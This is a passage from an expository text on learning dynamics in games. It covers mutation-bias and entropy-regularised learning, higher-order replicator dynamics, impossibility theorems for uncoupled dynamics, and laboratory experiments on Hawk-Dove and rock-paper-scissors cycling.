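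A weak pull is enough in matching pennies because the equilibrium is neutrally stable. If c is the equilibrium mix, the pull lowers the real part of every eigenvalue by M, so M must exceed any positive real part for the equilibrium to become stable. For two separate learners in Hawk-Dove, M must be above 1/6. A pull that strong also greatly affects where the learners settle. If M is 0.2 and c puts 0.3 on Hawk for both learners, each ends up playing Hawk with probability of about 0.39 instead of 0.5.

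### Mutation-bias learning

Bauer and colleagues add the pull to Cross's rule. After each trial, the learner updates its probabilities by Cross's rule and also adds θM(cᵢ − xᵢ) to each one. The learner needs no additional information, and when M = 0 the rule reduces to Cross's rule.

The pull also removes the traps at pure strategies. If the learner keeps taking another action that pays r, the probability of action i falls toward Mcᵢ/(r + M) instead of zero. With M = 0.05, cᵢ = 1/2 and r = 1, this floor is about 0.024, so the learner always takes action i again eventually.

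Bauer and colleagues first prove a counterpart of Börgers and Sarin's theorem for the replicator-mutator equation. They then prove that the equation converges in stable games, a class that includes zero-sum games between two separate learners. The proof treats the pull as a bonus payoff. If action i earned an extra Mcᵢ/xᵢ, the ordinary replicator equation would give

xᵢ(uᵢ + Mcᵢ/xᵢ − ū − M) = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ),

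which is the altered equation. The bonus is large for rare actions and shrinks as they become common. For any two different mixes x and z of one learner, it adds

−M × (sum of cᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ)²/(xᵢzᵢ))

to the expression that defines a stable game. This is negative, so the bonus makes a stable game strictly stable, and every path converges to a single rest point.

The formal result for the learners themselves is that, with suitable M and θ, they enter any given neighbourhood of the equilibrium infinitely often, with probability 1. The error bound in the proof holds for all starting points at once, so if θ is small, the learners are also very likely to be near the rest point at any given late trial, which infinitely many visits alone would not guarantee. They keep fluctuating around it because the step size stays fixed.

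In experiments, Bauer and colleagues compared their rule with two established ones. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning estimates each action's payoff and chooses by softmax. It updates the estimates for rarely used actions in larger steps, so that all estimates move at the same average speed. WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast policy hill-climbing", shifts probability toward the action with the highest estimate. It takes small steps when the current mix of actions does better than the learner's average past mix would, and large steps when it does worse.

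All players in a game used the same rule, and the mutation-bias rule used M = 0.05. All the rules converged in a version of matching pennies with uneven payoffs, where the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.30 and 0.70. The mutation-bias rule was the slowest and took about 500,000 trials. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning was 1.45 times as fast, and WoLF-PHC was 1.2 times as fast.

The rules ranked differently in larger games. In rock-paper-scissors, all of them needed about 700,000 trials to reach the equilibrium. In a five-action version, some runs of frequency-adjusted Q-learning settled away from the equilibrium. In a nine-action version, WoLF-PHC also failed, and its paths seemed to get stuck near the edge of the strategy space. The mutation-bias rule reached the equilibrium in both versions, after about 750,000 trials with five actions and 900,000 with nine. Its softmax variant, which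 had been twice as fast in matching pennies, failed with nine actions.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the competing rules might converge with other learning rates. The experiments are better evidence that success in small games doesn't carry over to large ones than that these rules can't work. The mutation-bias rule has a practical advantage because its equation can be used to predict which games it can handle.

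All the rules ended up cycling in three-player matching pennies, in which the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, the ordinary replicator equation has eigenvalues −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i at the equilibrium. A pull toward the even mix would need a strength M above 1/4 to make the equilibrium attracting.

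Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with a strong pull and weakening it over time, or setting M slightly below the learner's current shortfall from a best reply. They expect this to improve the trade-off between speed and accuracy but have not tested it.

### Entropy-regularised Q-learning

Q-learning with softmax choice has a similar built-in pull. In continuous time, one can describe it as exponential weights with scores that fade:

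dzᵢ/dt = uᵢ − Tzᵢ.

The mix x is still the softmax of the scores, and T is the temperature. As T goes to zero, old payoffs stop fading and the ordinary exponential-weights learner of Mertikopoulos and Sandholm returns. For positive T, the same derivation as before gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) − Txᵢ(ln xᵢ − (sum over j of xⱼ ln xⱼ)).

This is the replicator equation with a bonus of −T ln xᵢ in place of the mutation-bias rule's Mcᵢ/xᵢ. The learner behaves as if it valued the entropy of its mix, which is highest when the mix is even. The bonus again turns every stable game into a strictly stable one. In matching pennies the eigenvalues are −T ± i/2, the same as for a pull of strength M = T toward the even mix.

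The mutation and entropy terms differ near the edge. At a heads probability of 0.001, with M and T both 0.05, the mutation term raises that probability about 70 times as fast as the entropy term does. It is also less certain that Q-learning follows its equation. Bauer and colleagues point out that nobody has proved this for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, and they suspect that softmax choice makes the individual steps more variable.

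A rest point now satisfies x = softmax(u/T), which game theorists call a logit equilibrium. In *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) show that the best action at such a point earns at most T ln n more than the learner's average. They also prove that in any game with smoothly varying payoffs, a high enough T makes some logit equilibrium attract nearby paths.

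The learner can still miss the interior equilibrium. In a coordination game that pays 1 for matching on the first action and 1/2 for matching on the second, the interior equilibrium plays the first action with probability 1/3. With T = 1/2, a learner that plays against copies of itself converges to a probability of about 0.80 from every mixed start. The guarantee is also loose, because at this temperature it allows a shortfall of 0.35 in a game where the highest payoff is 1.

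### Learning from stored payoffs

A learner can also follow a different equation, such as the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, which responds only to above-average payoffs and converges in zero-sum games. But a learner can't follow it by responding to one payoff at a time. Against an opponent who plays heads half the time in matching pennies, heads earns the average payoff of 1/2, so the learner's strategy shouldn't change. A single trial of heads pays either 1 or 0, so its excess over 1/2, with negative values counted as zero, is either 1/2 or 0. This averages 1/4, when the correct excess is 0.

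Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, solve this by storing the last K payoffs and using the average for each action. They prove that two such learners follow the equation if K goes to infinity while the step size times K goes to zero. K must be large enough to average out chance variation in payoffs, but small enough that the learners' mixed strategies barely change while the K payoffs are collected.

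They also compared the dynamic itself with time averages of the replicator equation, in a rock-paper-scissors game where one pairing counted six times as much as the others. When they gave this extra weight to a different pairing, the dynamic soon approached the new equilibrium. The time averages adapted slowly because they still included all the earlier play.

### Responding to payoff trends

The pull and the entropy bonus move the rest point. A learner can avoid this by responding to changes in its payoffs. Suppose an exponential-weights learner adds k times the current payoff of each action to that action's accumulated score. The score then changes at the rate

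uᵢ + k duᵢ/dt,

so the learner responds partly to where payoffs are heading. At a rest point the payoffs are constant and the trend is zero, so the interior equilibrium stays exactly where it was.

If a small deviation ξ changes at the rate Jξ under the ordinary equation, the trend term gives

dξ/dt = J(ξ + k dξ/dt).

Each eigenvalue μ of the ordinary equation therefore becomes μ/(1 − kμ). In matching pennies with k = 1, ±i/2 becomes −0.2 ± 0.4i, and each turn around the equilibrium shrinks a nearby path's distance from it to about 4% of what it was. In three-player matching pennies with k = 2, the unstable pair 1/4 ± 0.43i becomes −1/4 ± 0.43i, so the equilibrium attracts nearby paths there too.

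The calculation assumes that the learner responds to its payoffs without delay. A more realistic learner adds k times a recent average of each action's payoff. The learner has to store this average as an extra variable, and researchers call such rules higher-order replicator dynamics. If the averaging time is short enough, the learner still converges to the interior equilibrium in both games, although in the three-player game k must lie between 1 and 4.

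### A rule for each equilibrium

In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) study how far memory can help learners reach equilibrium in general. In their rule, each learner subtracts a running average of its payoffs from its current payoffs, so the difference fades once payoffs stop changing. The learner feeds this difference into a linear memory and adds the output to its current payoffs before applying the replicator equation.

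They prove that any isolated interior equilibrium, in a game with any number of players and actions, attracts nearby paths under some choice of memories. The only other condition is that every small change in the mixes changes the payoff differences to first order, which holds in almost all games. The same memories work if the payoffs change slightly.

Each learner uses only its own payoffs during play, but the designer must fit the memories to the game. Toonsi and Shamma prove that no design works for all games by comparing two four-player games with the same payoff matrices. In one, each player's payoff depends on the next player, and the fourth's depends on the first. In the other, the first plays with the fourth and the second with the third. Changing the partners reverses the sign of the product of all the eigenvalues at the equilibrium, memories included. Exponential attraction requires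 every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which would give the product the same sign in both games. So a rule that makes the equilibrium attract exponentially in one game can't do so in the other.

Some equilibria also require learners that behave strangely. Toonsi and Shamma construct a rule that takes two learners in the ordinary coordination game from (0.75, 0.75) to the half-and-half equilibrium. The first learner's memory is unstable, meaning its contents can grow without limit. If this learner instead faces fixed payoffs of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, it ends up always choosing the second.

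Toonsi and Shamma show that reaching the mixed equilibrium requires an unstable memory in every two-action game where that equilibrium is a saddle for two learners, including Hawk-Dove. Zero-sum games don't require one if the learners use a related rule based on payoff gradients. With stable memories, the same rule can also reach the interior equilibrium of one three-action coordination game, but only from a small region around it.

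The theorem extends to learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. They estimate the other payoffs as an exponential-weights learner with the same feedback does, keep a small minimum probability for every action, and shrink their steps over time. Their mixed strategies then converge to the equilibrium with positive probability. This is a much weaker guarantee than certain convergence, because the result is local and the learners must first get close enough to the equilibrium by chance.

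### Memories that work for a whole class of games

In stable games, the same memory can work for every interior equilibrium. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* gives a condition on the memory that doesn't depend on the payoffs. If payoffs oscillate, the output of a linear memory oscillates too, usually with some delay. The memory is passive if its output is never more than a quarter of a cycle out of step with the payoffs, and strictly passive if it is always less than a quarter of a cycle out of step. A simple recent average is strictly passive.

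The paper proves that adding the output of any strictly passive memory to the accumulated scores makes an isolated interior equilibrium of a stable game attract nearby paths. One example adds two recent averages, the first over about one unit of time and the second over half a unit. With this addition, a learner playing rock-paper-scissors against copies of itself, with wins of 1 and losses of −1, spirals in to the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the remaining distance eventually shrinks by about 30% per unit of time. The paper also proves convergence from all starting points, but only for strictly stable games with a symmetric payoff matrix, where the ordinary replicator equation already converges.

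Abdelraouf and colleagues prove a converse in their later paper. For any stable memory that isn't passive, there is a strictly stable game with three actions whose equilibrium the memory makes unstable. Their example averages the payoffs and then averages the result, which delays fast oscillations by more than a quarter of a cycle. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 2.74, a loss −2.59 and a tie −0.15, a learner with this memory moves away from the equilibrium, while a learner without memory would converge to it.

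Outside stable games, the same paper finds equilibria that no stable memory of this kind can make attracting. The criterion is a positive real eigenvalue μ of the ordinary replicator equation at the equilibrium, which means that some deviation grows without oscillating. For example, the game with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −2) has μ = 1 at the even mix.

The proof is short. Let g(s) be the memory's response to a signal that grows like exp(st). With the memory added, a deviation can grow at the rate s if

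μ(1/s + g(s)) = 1.

For positive s, the left side is very large near s = 0 and goes to zero as s increases, so it must equal 1 at some positive s, whatever the memory.

### Rules that ignore the other player's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on the other players' actions but not on their payoff functions. They proved that no uncoupled dynamic is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium.

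The obstacle appears with two learners who have two actions each. Let x and y be their current mixes, and suppose x changes at a rate f(x, y) that depends smoothly on both mixes and on the first learner's payoffs, but not on the second's. At an interior equilibrium (p, q), the mix q makes the first learner's actions equally good, so q depends on the first learner's payoffs, while p depends on the second's. If the second learner's payoffs change slightly, p moves but q and f stay the same. The first learner must also rest at the new equilibrium, so f(x, q) is zero for every x near p. Near the equilibrium, the rate at which the first learner's mix changes therefore doesn't depend on that mix to first order, and the same holds for the second learner. The eigenvalues of the linearized system then sum to zero, so they can't all have negative real parts.

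With two learners, the eigenvalues may still be imaginary, so slow convergence is still possible. With three learners who have two actions each, there are three eigenvalues, and at least one is real. If none is zero and they sum to zero, at least one has a positive real part, and almost all nearby paths move away from the equilibrium. In three-player matching pennies, for example, the eigenvalues are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i, which sum to zero.

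The pull and the entropy bonus avoid this argument because they do not stop the learner exactly at the equilibrium. Memory avoids it by adding variables with their own eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of the mixes alone no longer have to sum to zero. Toonsi and Shamma therefore attribute the impossibility to the combination of ignoring other players' payoffs and having no memory. They note that an earlier trend-following rule had already learned the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

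Players can also find equilibria by experimenting at random if they remember some past play, as Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. For pure equilibria, remembering two periods is enough. A player repeats an action if no player changed actions between the two periods and the player's own action was a best reply, and otherwise picks at random. Eventually, the players reach a pure equilibrium by chance and stay there, though this may take very long in a large game.

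### Games that no memoryless dynamic solves

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that in some games no continuous dynamic on the players' mixes has long-run behaviour that coincides with the set of Nash equilibria. This holds without the restriction on information, even if the dynamic uses every player's payoffs and is designed for the particular game.

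Their example has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. Suppose every path approached this loop. The set of all pairs of mixes has no hole, so one can shrink the loop to a point without leaving the set. Running the dynamic for long enough from every stage of this shrinking would carry all the stages into a thin ring around the equilibria. The loop would then shrink to a point inside the ring, which is impossible because the ring has a hole. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, also states the result for approximate equilibria and for dynamics that move in discrete steps.

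This does not contradict Toonsi and Shamma's theorem, which concerns isolated equilibria, nearby starting points and learners with memory. It also doesn't rule out a dynamic that goes directly to one chosen equilibrium from every starting point. Such a dynamic would move away from the other equilibria, so its long-run behaviour would not coincide with the full set of equilibria.

Building that dynamic, however, requires computing the equilibrium first. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a convergent dynamic whose motion could be computed efficiently at each point, then P would equal PPAD. P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, in which case the conjecture implies that there is no general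 way around the difficulty.

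## What people do in games with an interior equilibrium

An experimenter can see which action a person takes but not the probabilities with which the person chose it. Most experiments on these games therefore track the share of a group that uses each action. This tests whether groups move as the population models predict. It is much weaker evidence that any one person follows Cross's rule, because many different individual rules can move a group in the same direction.

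### Hawk-Dove with one group and with two

Oprea and colleagues tested two predictions about Hawk-Dove on the same people. If players are matched within a single population, play should reach the mixed equilibrium. If there are two populations and players meet only members of the other one, one population should play Hawk and the other Dove. A Hawk earned 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove, while a Dove earned 3 against a Hawk and 9 against a Dove. The two actions earn the same on average when two-thirds of opponents play Hawk.

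Seven sessions had 12 students and one had 10, and each session lasted 20 periods of two minutes each. The software gave every student a random action at the start of a period, and students could then switch whenever they liked. They earned money continuously against the average of all their current opponents, and the screen showed their own payoff along with the opponents' average choice and payoff. Each student faced everyone else in the session in ten periods, and only the students in the other of two fixed halves in the remaining ten. The instructions mentioned both schemes, but nobody told the students which one applied, and the screen looked the same either way.

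| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks, predicted | 67% | 50% |
| Hawks, end of period | 69% | 58% |
| Gap between the halves, predicted | 21 points | 100 points |
| Gap between the halves, end of period | 23 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff, predicted | 56% of maximum | 100% of maximum |
| Total payoff, end of period | 55% of maximum | 77% of maximum |

With one group, the share of Hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. When six people on each side play Hawk with probability 2/3, chance alone produces the predicted gap of 21 percentage points between the sides. With two groups, the halves kept moving apart but hadn't fully separated when the period ended. On average, one student in the more hawkish half still played Dove, and one or two in the other half still played Hawk. Students in the less hawkish half had good reason to resist, since complete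 separation would give them a payoff of 3 and the other half 15.

Continuous time probably helped the groups separate. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman, with 10 to 16 rounds per game, two groups came within one player of complete separation in only 14% of cases.

The random starting actions allow a more specific test. Under the replicator equation, whichever half starts with more Hawks ends up as the Hawks. A much broader class of rules, in which each half merely moves toward the action with the higher payoff, determines the outcome only if one half starts above two-thirds Hawks and the other below. When the random start put each half on the side of two-thirds where it had ended the previous period, the earlier outcome returned in 17 of 19 cases. When the halves started on opposite sides but with their positions swapped, it returned in 9 of 20. When both halves started on the same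 side, the half with more Hawks had no detectable advantage, and the earlier outcome returned in 16 of 19 cases. The data thus support the broad class. They show no sign of the replicator equation's exact dividing line, but 19 cases are too few to rule it out.

In the one-group periods, only about 60% of students were using the better-paying action at any moment. The rest had little to gain by switching, because Hawk and Dove paid nearly the same. Many students specialised in one action instead of each playing Hawk two-thirds of the time. Lahkar and Seymour's model of a population of learners allows for this, because the population's average play can reach the equilibrium while individuals keep playing differently from one another.

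### Cycles in continuous time

Rock-paper-scissors is a harder test because the replicator equation predicts which way a group circles as well as where it ends up. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, compared games with the same equilibrium, 1/4 Rock, 1/4 Paper and 1/2 Scissors. In the stable game, against any given choice by the opponent, winning adds five times as much to the payoff from a tie as losing takes away. In the unstable game, winning adds only a fifth as much as losing takes away. By Zeeman's theorem, replicator paths lead to the equilibrium in the stable game and out to the edge in the unstable one. A third game swapped the roles of Rock and Paper in the unstable game, so groups should circle the other way.

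Eleven groups of eight students each played 25 three-minute periods, and each student's payoff depended on the group's average mix. The screen showed a triangle of all possible mixes, with a heat map of what each would currently earn, and students clicked on the mix they wanted. In the "slow" treatment, a student's actual mix moved gradually toward the chosen point, taking ten seconds to go from one corner to another. In the "instant" treatment, it jumped straight there. Two further treatments divided the period into 20 nine-second rounds, one allowing any mix and the other only pure strategies.

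In a typical period of the slow treatment, a group circled the equilibrium about ten times. The cycles went in the predicted direction in all three games, including the reversed game. They were larger in the unstable game, where the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the equilibrium was about 0.21, compared with 0.12 in the stable game.

But neither game ended as the replicator equation predicts. In the stable game, the cycles usually shrank from one period to the next but never died out, and the groups were still about 0.1 from the equilibrium in later periods. In the unstable game, the groups stayed well inside the Shapley triangle, which is typically 0.43 from the equilibrium, so they remained far from the edge.

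Cason and colleagues think the smoothed best-response dynamic fits better. They model choices with a softmax whose precision is λ, where a higher λ means that people respond more sharply to payoff differences. In the unstable game, the rest point attracts when λ is below about 0.18. Above that, an attracting cycle appears and grows toward the Shapley triangle as λ increases. This can explain medium-sized cycles in the unstable game, but not the persistent cycles in the stable game, where the rest point attracts at every λ. They suggest that the cycles in the stable game persist because people adjust in steps that are too large. A group that overshoots can keep circling an equilibrium that smaller steps would reach. Consistent with this, the cycles were smallest in the slow treatment and largest with pure strategies in rounds.

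Chance probably accounts for much of the distance from equilibrium in the pure-strategy treatment. If eight people each chose independently with the equilibrium probabilities, the group's typical distance would be 0.28. The observed distances were about 0.30 in the stable game and 0.36 in the unstable one.

Cason and colleagues measured the direction of cycling by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible mixes and counting how often the group's mix crossed it each way. They found no consistent direction when people played the stable game in rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this finding. It corrects two mathematical mistakes in the counting method, moves the line across the whole triangle, and reports significant cycles in all the treatments with rounds.

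### Averages over a cycle

The time average of a replicator path never settles in the unstable game, but people who give more weight to recent play than to old play would go round the Shapley triangle at a steady pace, so their average over many circuits would converge. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins named the limit the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon". In the unstable game it differs slightly from the Nash equilibrium:

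| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, both games | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| TASP, unstable game | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Unstable game, instant | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Unstable game, slow | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Stable game, instant | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Stable game, rounds with pure strategies | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Cason and colleagues had five treatments with unstable payoffs, counting the reversed game. Their tests reject the Nash frequencies in all five and the TASP in only two. The averages are closer to the TASP than to the Nash frequencies in every treatment except the slow one with the unstable game.

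In the bottom row of the table, people who played the stable game in rounds with pure strategies had almost exactly the averages that the TASP predicts for the unstable game, even though the stable game has no Shapley triangle. Averages near the TASP therefore don't show that a group has been cycling around the triangle. The reversed game is better evidence, because there the TASP puts 0.31 on the first action and 0.24 on the second, the opposite order, and the groups averaged 0.30 and 0.24.

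*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) reports an earlier experiment with games in which the two predictions are far apart. It added a fourth action, Dumb, which is never the best reply to any single action but can be the best reply to a mixture. Players choose Dumb half the time at the Nash equilibrium, but the TASP in the unstable version gives it no weight. The 144 students played 80 rounds in groups of 12, paired at random each round. After each round they saw their opponent's action, their own payoff and the choices of the whole group. Some groups earned 2.5 times as much real money per point as others.

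| | High pay | Low pay |
|---|---|---|
| Dumb, unstable game | 26% | 37% |
| Dumb, stable game | 38% | 42% |

People played Dumb least often in the unstable game with high pay, as the learning theory predicts. They also played Dumb less often when pay was high, contrary to the rival theory of quantal response equilibrium. That theory assumes people make random errors, but fewer when more is at stake, so it predicts that higher pay brings play closer to the Nash equilibrium in both games.

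The size of the effect is less convincing. People who chose at random would play Dumb 25% of the time, which is close to the lowest figure in the table. The share of Dumb also tended to rise during the sessions, whereas a group approaching the Shapley triangle should eventually stop playing it. When Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, they estimated average values of λ between about 0.01 and 0.07. The equilibrium in this game becomes unstable only when λ is above 0.17, so the fitted model doesn't predict the instability that the experiment was designed to detect.

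### Cycles in separate rounds

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, kept the equilibrium at one third for each move and varied only the payoff for a win. A loss paid 0, a tie 1, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4. Under the replicator equation, the equilibrium is unstable when a win pays 1.1, which adds less to a tie's payoff than a loss subtracts; neutrally stable at 2, where the two amounts are equal; and attracting at 4, where a win adds more. Thirty groups of 12 students played 100 rounds, and in each round every student's choice was played against those of all 11 others. After each round, students saw their own payoff and either the group's choices or its average payoff.

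Hoffman and colleagues measured how many of the 12 people would have to switch for each option to have four. If everyone chose independently and at random, this number would average about 1.9, and a group's average over 100 rounds would lie between 1.70 and 2.11 with 95% probability. Nine of the ten groups in the unstable game were above this range. Of the other 20 groups, 19 were inside it and one was below. The difference remained when they used only the last 50 rounds, so early play alone doesn't explain it.

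There was no noticeable difference in how the groups played when the payoff for a win was 2 and when it was 4, although the equilibrium is attracting under the replicator equation only when the payoff is 4. The smoothed best-response dynamic converges in both games. Simulated reinforcement learners also differed only slightly between the two games, so this result is not strong evidence against reinforcement.

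*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) studied 360 students, who played in 60 groups of six for 300 rounds. In each round, students played a randomly chosen member of their group, then saw both actions and their own payoff. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. On average, students chose Rock 36% of the time, Paper 33% and Scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium.

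The groups also rotated slowly around the centre, which these averages don't show. Wang and colleagues added up the angles by which each group's mix turned around the centre from one round to the next, leaving out one group in which students rarely changed their actions. At every win payoff, the groups turned on average from Rock to Paper to Scissors, at 0.018 to 0.031 turns per round, or one turn in about 32 to 56 rounds. The rotation was slightly faster in the second half of the session, and its speed had no significant relation to the win payoff. The groups kept circling even when a win was worth 100, a payoff at which the equilibrium attracts strongly under the replicator equation.

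Such slow cycles are easy to miss. A group would complete only about half a cycle in each 20-round period that Cason and colleagues used.

### How individuals respond to wins and losses

Wang and colleagues also looked at what each student did after a win, a tie or a loss. Winners tended to repeat their action. When a win paid 2 or more, losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent. For example, a student who played Scissors and lost to Rock was most likely to play Paper next.

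Under this pattern, individuals and the group move in opposite directions. Losers switch from Scissors to Paper, from Paper to Rock and from Rock to Scissors, while the group moves from Rock to Paper to Scissors. If Rock is slightly too common, Scissors players lose more often, and many of them switch to Paper. Paper players win more often and stay with Paper. The group therefore shifts from Rock toward Paper.

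Wang and colleagues used only the measured response probabilities to calculate rotation speeds between 0.017 and 0.035 turns per round, very close to the observed speeds. They found almost no rotation in a model where each person's next action depends only on that person's last action, so the cycles come from how people respond to each other.

Cross's rule can't produce the response to losses, because a loss paid 0 in this experiment and a payoff of 0 leaves the learner's probabilities unchanged under the rule. The rule also doesn't use the opponent's action, which the students saw and apparently responded to. Their groups still turned in the direction that the replicator equation predicts, so the direction of group motion is weak evidence of how individuals learn.

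Hoffman and colleagues found behaviour closer to simple reinforcement when people had less information. Students who saw only their own payoff and the group average were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat an action after earning above the average than after earning below it. Those who saw the group's choices seemed to choose among ways of responding to the most common action, such as copying it or playing the action that beats it. They were only 3 percentage points more likely to keep the same way of responding when their payoff hadn't fallen than when it had.

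### Fitting learning rules to data

To test how well a learning rule predicts people's choices, Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, and added one of their own. They simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. Their basic reinforcement model, the one-parameter rule whose steps shrink with experience, robustly outperformed the equilibrium predictions. Allowing the learner to forget old payoffs improved the model's predictions further.

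But researchers had chosen those games for their own purposes, and the equilibrium predicted play much less accurately in some researchers' games than in others'. So Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, drew 40 constant-sum games at random, each with two actions per player and a unique mixed equilibrium. Each pair of people played one game for 500 rounds. The players knew the chances of winning for every combination of actions, and a win paid 4 cents. One pair played each of the first 30 games, and nine pairs played each of the other ten.

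In one of the games, the first player wins with probability 63% if both players choose A, 17% if both choose B, 8% if only the first chooses A, and 1% if only the second does. At the equilibrium, the first player chooses A about 23% of the time and the second about 13%. Over the last 100 rounds, the first players in the nine pairs chose A 54% of the time on average, and the second players 22%. A was the better choice for the first player against an opponent who chose it 22% of the time, so the first players had no reason to move toward the equilibrium.

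Erev and colleagues compared models by the number of pairs of players one would have to watch in a game before their average predicted the next pair as well as the model did. For the first 100 rounds, the equilibrium scored less than one pair, while the best reinforcement models scored just over 37. For the last 100 rounds, the equilibrium scored between one and two pairs, and every other model scored more than ten.

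In those last rounds, though, impulse balance equilibrium and a variant of fictitious play both did better than reinforcement. Impulse balance equilibrium, a formula by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, predicts how often experienced players choose each action but includes no learning. A rule can therefore predict average choices well without describing how people arrive at them.

Researchers can also estimate a learning rule from the order of individual choices. For the 2009 experiment with Dumb, Cason and colleagues fitted a model that includes both reinforcement and fictitious play as special cases. One parameter is the weight people give to payoffs they would have earned from other actions, which is 1 in fictitious play. The estimates were close to 0, as if people learned only from payoffs they had received. This appears to support rules such as Cross's, though Cason and colleagues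 call it puzzling because the students could easily work out the other payoffs. They also warn that treating different people as identical learners can bias such estimates. Allowing for differences between people raised the weight slightly in some treatments, but to no more than 0.11.

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four standard methods for identifying learning rules on artificial data generated from known rules. All four had difficulty telling the rules apart, even though one of the candidates had produced the data. A good fit to real choices is even weaker evidence that people use the fitted rule, because the true rule may not be among the candidates.

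Salmon's follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, reports an experiment that collected other kinds of data to get around this problem. The results suggest that people change their decision rule as they gain experience. If so, no rule with fixed parameters, even one more elaborate than Cross's, describes a person throughout a session.
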